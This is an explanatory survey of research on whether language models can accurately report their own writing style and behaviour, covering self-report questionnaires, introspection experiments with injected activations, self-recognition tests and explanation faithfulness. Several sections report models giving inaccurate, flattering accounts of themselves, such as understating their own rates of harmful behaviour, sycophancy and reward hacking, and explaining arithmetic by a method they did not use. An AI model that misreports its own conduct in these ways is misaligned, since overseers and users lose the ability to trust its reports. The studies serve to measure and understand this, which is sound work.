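The study most relevant to style is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras. Earlier studies had given models personality tests written for people, so a poor match with behaviour might only have meant that human traits don't suit chatbots. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do. Each model rated 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other 60 items described a situation and offered four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new chat.

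A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the statements into five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and structuring answers), deference (sticking to the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests), boldness (originality and confidence), and verbosity (a tendency to add preambles, disclaimers and offers to do more).

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, producing 2,500 responses. Three AI judges rated the responses on the five traits, with no judge rating models from its own company, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the results correlated across the models.

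| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed in their ratings of which models were cautious or wordy, so most of these traits are visible in the responses. The models' descriptions of themselves had little relation to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

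Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), so a user who wants short answers learns very little by asking a model how verbose it is. This may be because the statements behind the trait are mostly about unrequested extras. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.35 with the number of offers to do more, the only one of these counts for which the margin of error excluded zero. Similarly, the statements for responsiveness include some about structuring answers, but models that scored themselves high on it did not use noticeably more markdown (0.09).

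The network may contain better information about length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that researchers can use a model's internal activations to estimate how much of its response is left, though this doesn't show that the model uses this information.

The table also gives a reason for caution about AI judges, which many studies of style rely on. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so checking them only against AI judges would have made them look fairly accurate. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement with the judges. Contreras suspects that the judges and the models describing themselves learned the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds during training. The difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance, in one test among several, so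 the result needs replicating.

### Why consistent answers can be wrong

The questionnaire passed the usual checks for consistency. When Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15, the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or higher for every trait.

But this shows only that the answers varied little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as consistent when it answered 47 in all 200 requests for a random number, and that consistency isn't a sign of accuracy. Asking 30 times averages out random variation between answers but can't correct an error in the model's probabilities. If training has made a model 90% likely to agree that it keeps its answers short, it will usually agree however long its answers are.

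Rating a statement and writing an essay are different prediction tasks, and a model can learn either one without the other. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe a helpful assistant without making their behaviour match the description.

The answers were also consistent only while the format stayed the same. The 60 situations targeted the same tendencies as the 240 statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model that rated itself as wordy was no more likely to choose the wordy response to an imagined request. This slightly weakens the case against self-reports. If models respond differently in surveys than in ordinary chat, that may explain some of the gap between their self-descriptions and their behaviour, and another way of asking might produce more accurate answers.

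### What 25 models can show

A correlation across 25 models is imprecise. The margin of error for the verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, which includes zero. With five traits, there is about a 12% chance that at least one correlation reaches 0.40 by luck, if the traits are independent. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Two further checks make it less likely that the correlation for verbosity is due to chance. When Contreras calculated the correlation separately for each of the 20 requests, it was positive for 13 and reliably above zero on average. It also stayed between 0.20 and 0.47 when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn.

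The average over all five traits is more precise, at 0.09 with a margin from −0.07 to 0.18. This rules out a moderate match on average. The margin for guardedness (−0.49 to 0.16) also rules one out, but the margins for responsiveness, boldness and verbosity do not, because their upper ends are 0.46 or higher.

Noisy ratings could also hide a real match. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

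For verbosity, the self-reports had a reliability close to 1, where 1 means no noise, but the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. Even a perfect match between self-description and behaviour would therefore have produced a correlation of about 0.56. Correcting for this raises the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71, though the corrected figure is rough because the reliability estimate is uncertain.

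Noise in people's ratings doesn't explain the mismatch for guardedness. Their ratings were most reliable for this trait, at 0.62, so perfectly accurate self-descriptions could have reached a correlation of about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Developers train models to value caution, and Contreras suggests that models may therefore call themselves careful regardless of how careful they are.

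### Habits in everyday tasks

A model could describe its own habits accurately even if it can't accurately compare them with other models' habits. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to name their own most common behaviour.

First, 18 models each carried out 86 everyday tasks three times. The models could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. An AI judge then classified every attempt on 23 habits, including when the model asks the user questions, whether it suggests next steps, and how heavily it uses decorative symbols.

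The habits were stable enough for a model to describe accurately. About 80% of the time, a profile of a model's habits on 10% of the tasks was enough to identify that model from its behaviour on the other 90%. The habits were also hard to change. When the researchers told Gemma 4 31B to adopt the behaviour it showed least often for each habit, the average frequency of that behaviour rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%.

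Fourteen of the models then answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The answer they gave most often matched their most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with 16 of 23 habits (69.6%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with 8 (34.8%).

The scores of individual models are rough, since a random guesser would often get anywhere from 5 to 10 habits right. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of cases, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be the judge's. The average score is still clearly better than guessing, though on average the models get about half the habits wrong.

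Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. Suppose 12 of the 14 models usually suggest next steps. If all 14 said they did, simply because AI assistants usually do, 12 would be right without any self-knowledge. The 18 models did behave alike in many ways, with an average total variation distance of only 0.20 between two models' mixes of behaviour. Some of the 50.9% may therefore reflect what models know about AI assistants in general.

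### Whom do the answers describe?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separated these two kinds of knowledge with generic-agent questions, which repeat a question about the model's own behaviour but ask about "capable AI agents in general" instead. If a model has special knowledge of itself, it should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself.

The study used nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It tested six small or mid-sized models, and it tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

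In one evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, in each of many academic subjects, and then asked the model to predict these rates. They correlated the predictions with behaviour across subjects, within a single model. The correlation therefore shows whether the model could predict in which subjects it gives in most often, while Contreras's correlations show whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect how they differ from each other.

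Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. This scored zero because it didn't identify the subjects where Llama gave in more often. The other models' average behaviour was a better predictor of Llama's, with a correlation of 0.37.

The table shows the average correlations over all nine evaluations.

| What the models saw | Asked about themselves | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
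|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions helped a lot, but asking models about themselves did not. The two ways of asking that scored 0.24 and 0.28 did about equally well, since the difference is within the margin of error. The 0.35 is higher partly because it averages the answers of several models, which cancels out some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, in which they scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

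Records of a model's past behaviour were no more useful to that model than to another model. When models saw their own measured rates in other situations, their predictions reached 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same records and told which model they came from.

When all models behave alike, a failure to show self-knowledge means little, because there is hardly anything specific to know. This applies to the capability evaluation, where mostly the same subjects are hard for all models. Models differed most in two evaluations of whether agents follow a policy. In those, when models were shown the test questions, their answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than their answers about a generic agent did (0.11 against −0.09 in one evaluation and 0.22 against 0.02 in the other). This may not be self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted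 the behaviour about as well (0.24 and 0.21). The first-person wording may have made the question easier to answer without drawing on anything specific to the model.

Models' self-predictions may still contain a little information specific to the model making them. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behaviour of other models, the self-predictions that models made while seeing the test questions added a correlation of 0.12. A model could also get this result by reading the questions carefully, so it doesn't prove self-knowledge.

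Their explanation is that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and answer from that. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. (Training a model on records of its behaviour can improve some narrow predictions, but it also changes the behaviour.)

None of the nine evaluations measured prose style, so their figures may not apply to claims like "I tend to be brief". But *Represented but misread* (2026) points in the same direction. In that study, models judged whether chat messages came from people or from AI. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, many nouns and adjectives, and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. These features fit the formal style of earlier assistants better than the style of current models imitating a group chat. The paper suggests that the models had learned an outdated stereotype from writing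 about AI, but it could not test this. Its analysis shows only which features correlated with the models' judgments.

If the stereotype also shapes self-reports, a model asked about its own style may describe that of its predecessors. Em dashes would make a good test because Meta's Llama models used none in Freeburg's essays, even though people widely associate the habit with AI. A Llama model that described itself as overusing them would be repeating what people say about chatbots. Researchers could ask several models to predict how often they, and AI assistants in general, use em dashes in different kinds of text, then compare the predictions with counts from the models' own writing.

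### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did have one clear effect. In the six evaluations that measured harmful behaviour, the models' predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact test questions.

The models predicted higher scores for themselves on the capability evaluation, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Their self-reports, made from a description alone, also fell below their measured rates, by 19 points on average and by 42 points on PropensityBench, which tests for misuse. This means they were not simply better behaved than the agents they had in mind. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the measured rates, but they added the comparison between the two kinds of question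 after seeing the test results, so that comparison is worth repeating with new data.

This bias also helps explain the very low score of 0.04. If a model's answers put its rate of misbehaviour at zero in every situation, they can't show where it misbehaves more. The correlation rose to 0.22 when Blandfort and Pawar instead asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, a question that a model can answer without giving a rate.

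Contreras had the same problem while writing the questionnaire. Every model disagrees when asked to admit that it does something "unnecessarily", so Contreras avoided such wording. Even so, all 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5.

A similar bias could easily affect self-reports about style, since "concise" is a compliment and "repetitive" is a criticism. If so, a user would get a more candid answer by asking what AI assistants tend to do wrong when they write, though that answer would still be about AI assistants in general.

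### Do larger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on four evaluations that each involve a single reply. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17. When the models could see the test questions, the frontier models averaged 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32.

These margins are too wide to rule out a modest improvement. But where frontier models predicted better, the improvement was not specific to themselves. Their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, and asking them about a generic AI agent worked just as well as asking them about themselves. Reasoning before answering helped two of the three frontier models when they had the test questions, but it improved their answers about AI agents in general by a similar amount.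 They seem to have become better at predicting how an AI assistant would respond, which isn't self-knowledge.

The frontier models also behaved so uniformly in some of the longer agent tasks that there was no variation to predict. The comparison therefore can't show whether they have more self-knowledge in that kind of work.

### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some studies find a much closer match. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. In separate chats, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

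The models sometimes declined to give donation advice, and all five declined more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. The prompts contained no instructions to act on these preferences, and the models could not have been copying their earlier answers because the chats were separate.

The match mostly disappeared for behaviour that was harder to control than giving advice. Slama and colleagues had the models answer reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they had ranked high, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks with tools, though they had too few trials to detect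 a small one.

These results conflict less with Blandfort and Pawar's than they seem to. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, so a model can answer both from the same associations. To predict how often it will give in to a user on chemistry questions compared with law questions, a model needs information about behaviour that is very different from making the prediction. Describing its own prose is closer to this kind of prediction, because choosing "concise" over "wordy" has little in common with writing 800 words.

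Slama and colleagues also didn't check whether one model's preferences would predict another model's advice. Such predictions might be quite accurate. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferences elicited from several models were similar. Most were unsurprising, such as preferring that more lives be saved. If most models share a preference, using it to predict a model's advice correctly is no evidence that the model knows anything specific to itself.

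Other work shows that consistent preferences need not affect behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models predicted about 94% of that model's choices between pairs set aside for testing. Yet the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict the results of games they then played. The predictions were most consistently off for how much money a model won for itself.

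### Saying it in the same conversation

A self-report can also become more accurate because the model has just made it. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific tasks, such as whether they would flip cards carefully in a gambling game. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, and checked whether a model's answers and behaviour changed together.

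When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 for three of the four tasks, about as high as in studies of people. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. On the fourth task, which measured implicit bias, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

When Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, measured by whether a model went along with a wrong majority, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence fitted its answers.

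The self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly similar when the researchers separated the conversations, but the behaviour changed, most likely because the questions and answers had worked like an instruction while they were in the text. This fits the earlier evidence that models take their style partly from previous turns. If a chatbot says "I tend to be brief" and then writes a short answer, the statement may have helped to produce it. To find out whether the chatbot was brief to begin with, a user would have to look at its answers in chats where it hadn't said this.

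Giving a model a persona doesn't solve the problem. The researchers assigned 30 personas, which made the self-reports more stable and often more varied. But in separate conversations, none of the nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict behaviour improved enough to count as a success. A chatbot given a persona may therefore describe it convincingly without acting on it.

### How the question changes the gap

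Studies disagree partly because they allow models different answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. It also gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflicted. It then ranked 16 values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings.

They ran this comparison in three ways. When models had to pick a side on both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match varied widely between models. When models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the match improved markedly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could give those answers to the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

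The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains much of this. When a model must choose between two values it treats as equal, its choice adds noise to its ranking. Letting it abstain on the abstract questions removes that noise and keeps its strong preferences. But some models abstained on almost every dilemma, so their rankings from the dilemmas depended on only a few choices. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the models act on their values.

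Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking and often moved them further away, especially for Claude models. Text in a conversation can evidently influence a model's behaviour without making it match a long list of stated priorities. Kocielnik and colleagues saw a stronger effect with questions about one specific task.

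The same difficulty would arise in a survey about style. "Do you write short or long answers?" has no correct reply for a model that writes two lines about a capital city and two pages about a war. "It depends" would be accurate but hard to score, and a forced choice would omit how length varies with the question. Asking the model how many words it would use to explain how a kettle works avoids both problems, because anyone can then request the explanation in several new chats and compare the word counts with the model's estimate.

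## Do models have any inside knowledge of how they write?

A model's description of itself mostly fits AI assistants in general, as the generic-agent questions showed. But the model might still have some information about itself that an outsider can't get, which researchers call privileged access. Its output is computed from internal activations that users never see, and it could in principle report something about them. Researchers usually test for privileged access by giving an outsider the same information as the model and checking whether the model still predicts its own behavior more accurately than the outsider does.

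### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) built such a test from very short answers. In one example, the prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country, and the model answers "Togo". In a separate chat, the researchers quote the prompt and ask what the second character of the model's response would be. The right answer is "o". Asking for one letter prevents the model from succeeding by just answering the quoted prompt.

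Without special training, models did poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 70B 48.5% on datasets left out of the training.

The outsider was a second model trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one being more capable. More training examples didn't close the gap. But for GPT-3.5, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

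Self-prediction training also made Llama better at predicting the spread of its answers. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When predicting the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a 70% chance. On a task like this, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples had shown only the most likely answer to each prompt, not these probabilities.

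Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself by working out its answer internally, then identifying the property it was asked about. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would count as privileged access but argue that it is not introspection in the strong sense, because a network can run its usual computation without representing that computation.

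A bigger problem for questions about style is that the method worked only for short answers. The models had trouble predicting the third word of their output or the main character's name in a story they would write. The number of dashes in an essay depends on hundreds of words, each of which depends on the words before it.

### From one answer to a habit

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training on four newer models, then tested whether it also helped the models predict their general tendencies, such as how often they give in to a user in different academic subjects. The table shows the results before and after training.

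| Model | Correct predictions about single answers | Correlation between self-reports and tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting single answers, but their knowledge of their own tendencies hardly changed. Even before this training, DeepSeek predicted single answers well above the 38.4% it would have scored by always guessing the most common one, so newer models may need less training for this task. Some of DeepSeek's initial accuracy could come from knowing what any capable model would answer.

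Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation, which they have not tested. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its activations already contain information about that answer, and training only has to connect this information to the prediction. But no single set of activations contains an average over many prompts, which follows from the network's weights. A model might therefore be able to report that its next token will probably be a dash, but not how many dashes it uses per 1,000 words.

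Training a model directly on its tendencies causes another problem. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own rates of agreement. The models became much better at predicting these rates, but the training also changed the rates. Llama's behaviour moved about five times as far as Gemma's, so Llama's predictions partly described the model it had been before. (Binder and colleagues had allowed for a similar change by training the outsider on the first model's behaviour after its self-prediction training.)

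The gains were also narrow. Self-reports about demographic bias improved in all four models, but in three of them, part of the improvement came from the model becoming more like other models, which made it easier to predict. After Blandfort and Pawar subtracted this effect, each model still had a model-specific gain of between 0.07 and 0.29 in correlation. They found no consistent gain for sycophancy or capability.

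### Habits that training has added

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that researchers have just trained into them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to show tendencies such as making risky decisions. When asked, the models could describe the tendency, though nobody had told them about it. They couldn't have based this description on what AI assistants are generally like, because most assistants don't favour risk.

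A model could still describe its trained tendency accurately without examining its own behaviour. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a follow-up study found that a single direction in the activations, specific to that tendency, could capture the process. If training shifts a model towards risk, the same shift could affect both its choices and how it describes itself. The description would then be accurate only because it and the choices have a common cause.

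Singh and colleagues discuss a stricter experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give randomly generated weights to different factors in a decision. The models reported these weights accurately, and the controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred the weights from the question. But the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. A correct stored fact would be just as useful to a user who wants to know about a model's style.

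A model's everyday style is a harder case than either of these. In both, researchers deliberately trained in a single tendency, while everyday style combines many small habits from pretraining and every stage of post-training. A closer test would be to fine-tune a model on essays that are full of semicolons but never mention them, then ask it about its punctuation and compare its answers with those it gave before fine-tuning.

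### Noticing a change in the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) added a steering vector for a concept to a Claude model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about.

One of the vectors was stylistic and came from comparing a prompt written in capital letters with a control prompt. When Lindsey added it, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting, before its output contained anything that could have revealed the answer.

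Lindsey chose that example because it was striking. Across 50 randomly selected words, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. A success meant reporting an injection before naming the concept, and then naming the right one. The model never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and adding the same directions didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But the prompt had explained the experiment, and when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

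In another experiment, closer to the question of how a model writes, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the direction for "bread" to the activations just before the word, the model was more likely to accept it as intended. Its answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations as well as the text. But the result also shows that its account can be wrong, because Lindsey had inserted the word in both cases.

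Later studies confirmed that open models can detect injections but cast doubt on how much the models know about what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the layer where Qwen3 235B did best, it reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model could tell what had changed, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer.

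Qwen also became somewhat too likely to answer yes. At one setting, it agreed in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it reported real injections more often than it agreed with either claim, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result.

Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its activations unchanged. Four open models often called this an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may have been detecting that something was odd without being able to tell whether their activations had been changed. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

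Some evidence also suggests that simply asking models underestimates what they can detect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied injections. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms rising from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training seems to teach models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of this ability.

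Post-training also seems to create the ability to detect an injected concept. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers could test OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of training, and it first distinguished injection from no injection after preference training. The same study found that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

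Even if this ability were reliable, it wouldn't let a model identify its usual style, because an injection is a departure from the model's normal state and a habit is part of that state. A model that uses "rather than" in every answer has no basis for flagging the phrase as unusual. It would need to compare its normal state with that of other writers, which none of these experiments required.

### Recognising its own text

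A model that knew its own style should be able to pick out its own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested this by showing Llama 3 8B pairs of texts, one of which it had written. It could distinguish its own texts from human ones in all four datasets. It could also distinguish them from other models' texts in three of the four, but it was using length as a clue, and this second ability mostly disappeared when the texts were equally long.

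Llama did worse when it saw a single text and had to say whether it or a person had written it. It was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The base model did no better than guessing, so Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model had learned about its own output in post-training. But a model that had learned only how chatbots write would get much the same results, since it could tell its own writing from a person's but not from another chatbot's.

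They also found a direction in Llama's activations linked to claims of authorship. Adding enough of it made Llama claim to have written nearly every text, including those by people, and subtracting enough made it deny writing any of them.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten larger models the harder task of choosing the author from a list of all ten. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the 10% expected from random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94 to 98% of their answers, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 correctly identified all its own texts, but this is little evidence of self-recognition because it was a common answer whoever the author was.

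The models did no better when asked only whether they had written a text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. Longer texts offer more evidence of style, so a model that could recognize its own style should have scored higher on them.

The texts probably contained enough information to identify their authors, since the trained classifiers described earlier could do so from word choice alone. Some of the models' reasoning suggests that outdated information contributed to their errors. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as an author on the mistaken grounds that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 yet. This fits the earlier suggestion that models' picture of AI writing is outdated.

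In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 did far better at naming the company behind a text. This doesn't require inside knowledge, because Claude could identify competitors' texts too. To show inside knowledge, Claude would have to recognise its own texts more reliably than an equally capable GPT model recognises Claude's texts.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

The best-known evidence that models can be wrong about why they wrote something a particular way comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1.

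Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so it could have missed something, but the paths it revealed don't match Claude's explanation.

The same research shows why a correct explanation can also be weak evidence of inside knowledge. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had chosen "rabbit" before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. If Claude had said that it chose the rhyme first and built the line around it, it would have been right, but it could have learned that answer from human poets, who often describe their work this way.

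In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible explanations for their behaviour that don't reflect what happened in their minds. Both Singh and colleagues and Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to this paper.

An explanation can still be useful if it helps predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, one model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it eliminates 6 of every 20 errors, or 30%.

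Across the 18 models, explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of errors. To test whether this reflected inside knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the models' own explanations eliminated 35.9% of errors, while the substitutes eliminated 31.7%.

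So most of what made the explanations useful was also available to an outsider. The remaining advantage is real, but it may not come from introspection. A model that has learned to associate age with heart disease will probably mention age in its explanation and also give it weight in its next diagnosis. The explanation and the diagnosis would match because both reflect that association, even if the model had no record of how it reached the first answer.

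This result is compatible with the arithmetic example, where "I carried the 1" poorly describes what happened inside Claude but lets people correctly predict Claude's answers to similar sums. But in about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 once justified letting a car continue straight ahead, killing four men instead of four women, by saying that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

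Another way to test a model's explanation is to have the model change the text it identified as important. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to classify texts, such as film reviews, and then edit them just enough to change their classification. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any reader's judgment of a review, so success may require little self-knowledge.

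When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models name the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important. But the edits failed more often to reverse the models' verdicts. Asking for a more careful explanation can therefore produce one that is more convincing but less accurate.

All of these tests used tasks with a few possible answers. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their method to free text remains an open problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that the same model can give different answers and different explanations to the same input. An explanation of why one draft was short may therefore not fit the next draft, even if the request is the same.

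### Reporting on a style instruction

None of the studies in this section asked models whether they had followed a style instruction. A ban on em dashes would be easy to test. A researcher could ask a model for an essay without em dashes, ask it whether it used any, and count them. GPT-4.1 would be a good candidate because it kept using em dashes despite a ban.

A correct answer would not show inside knowledge, because the essay is still in the conversation, where the model or another one could read it. Recalling the instruction would not show it either, since the speech models that Lin and colleagues tested could recall the requested style after they had stopped using it.

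Inside knowledge matters more when a model says why it complied. Suppose a Llama model writes an essay without dashes under the ban and says it avoided them because the user asked. The explanation fits the essay, but the instruction probably made no difference, since Meta's Llama models used no dashes in Freeburg's essays even without a ban.
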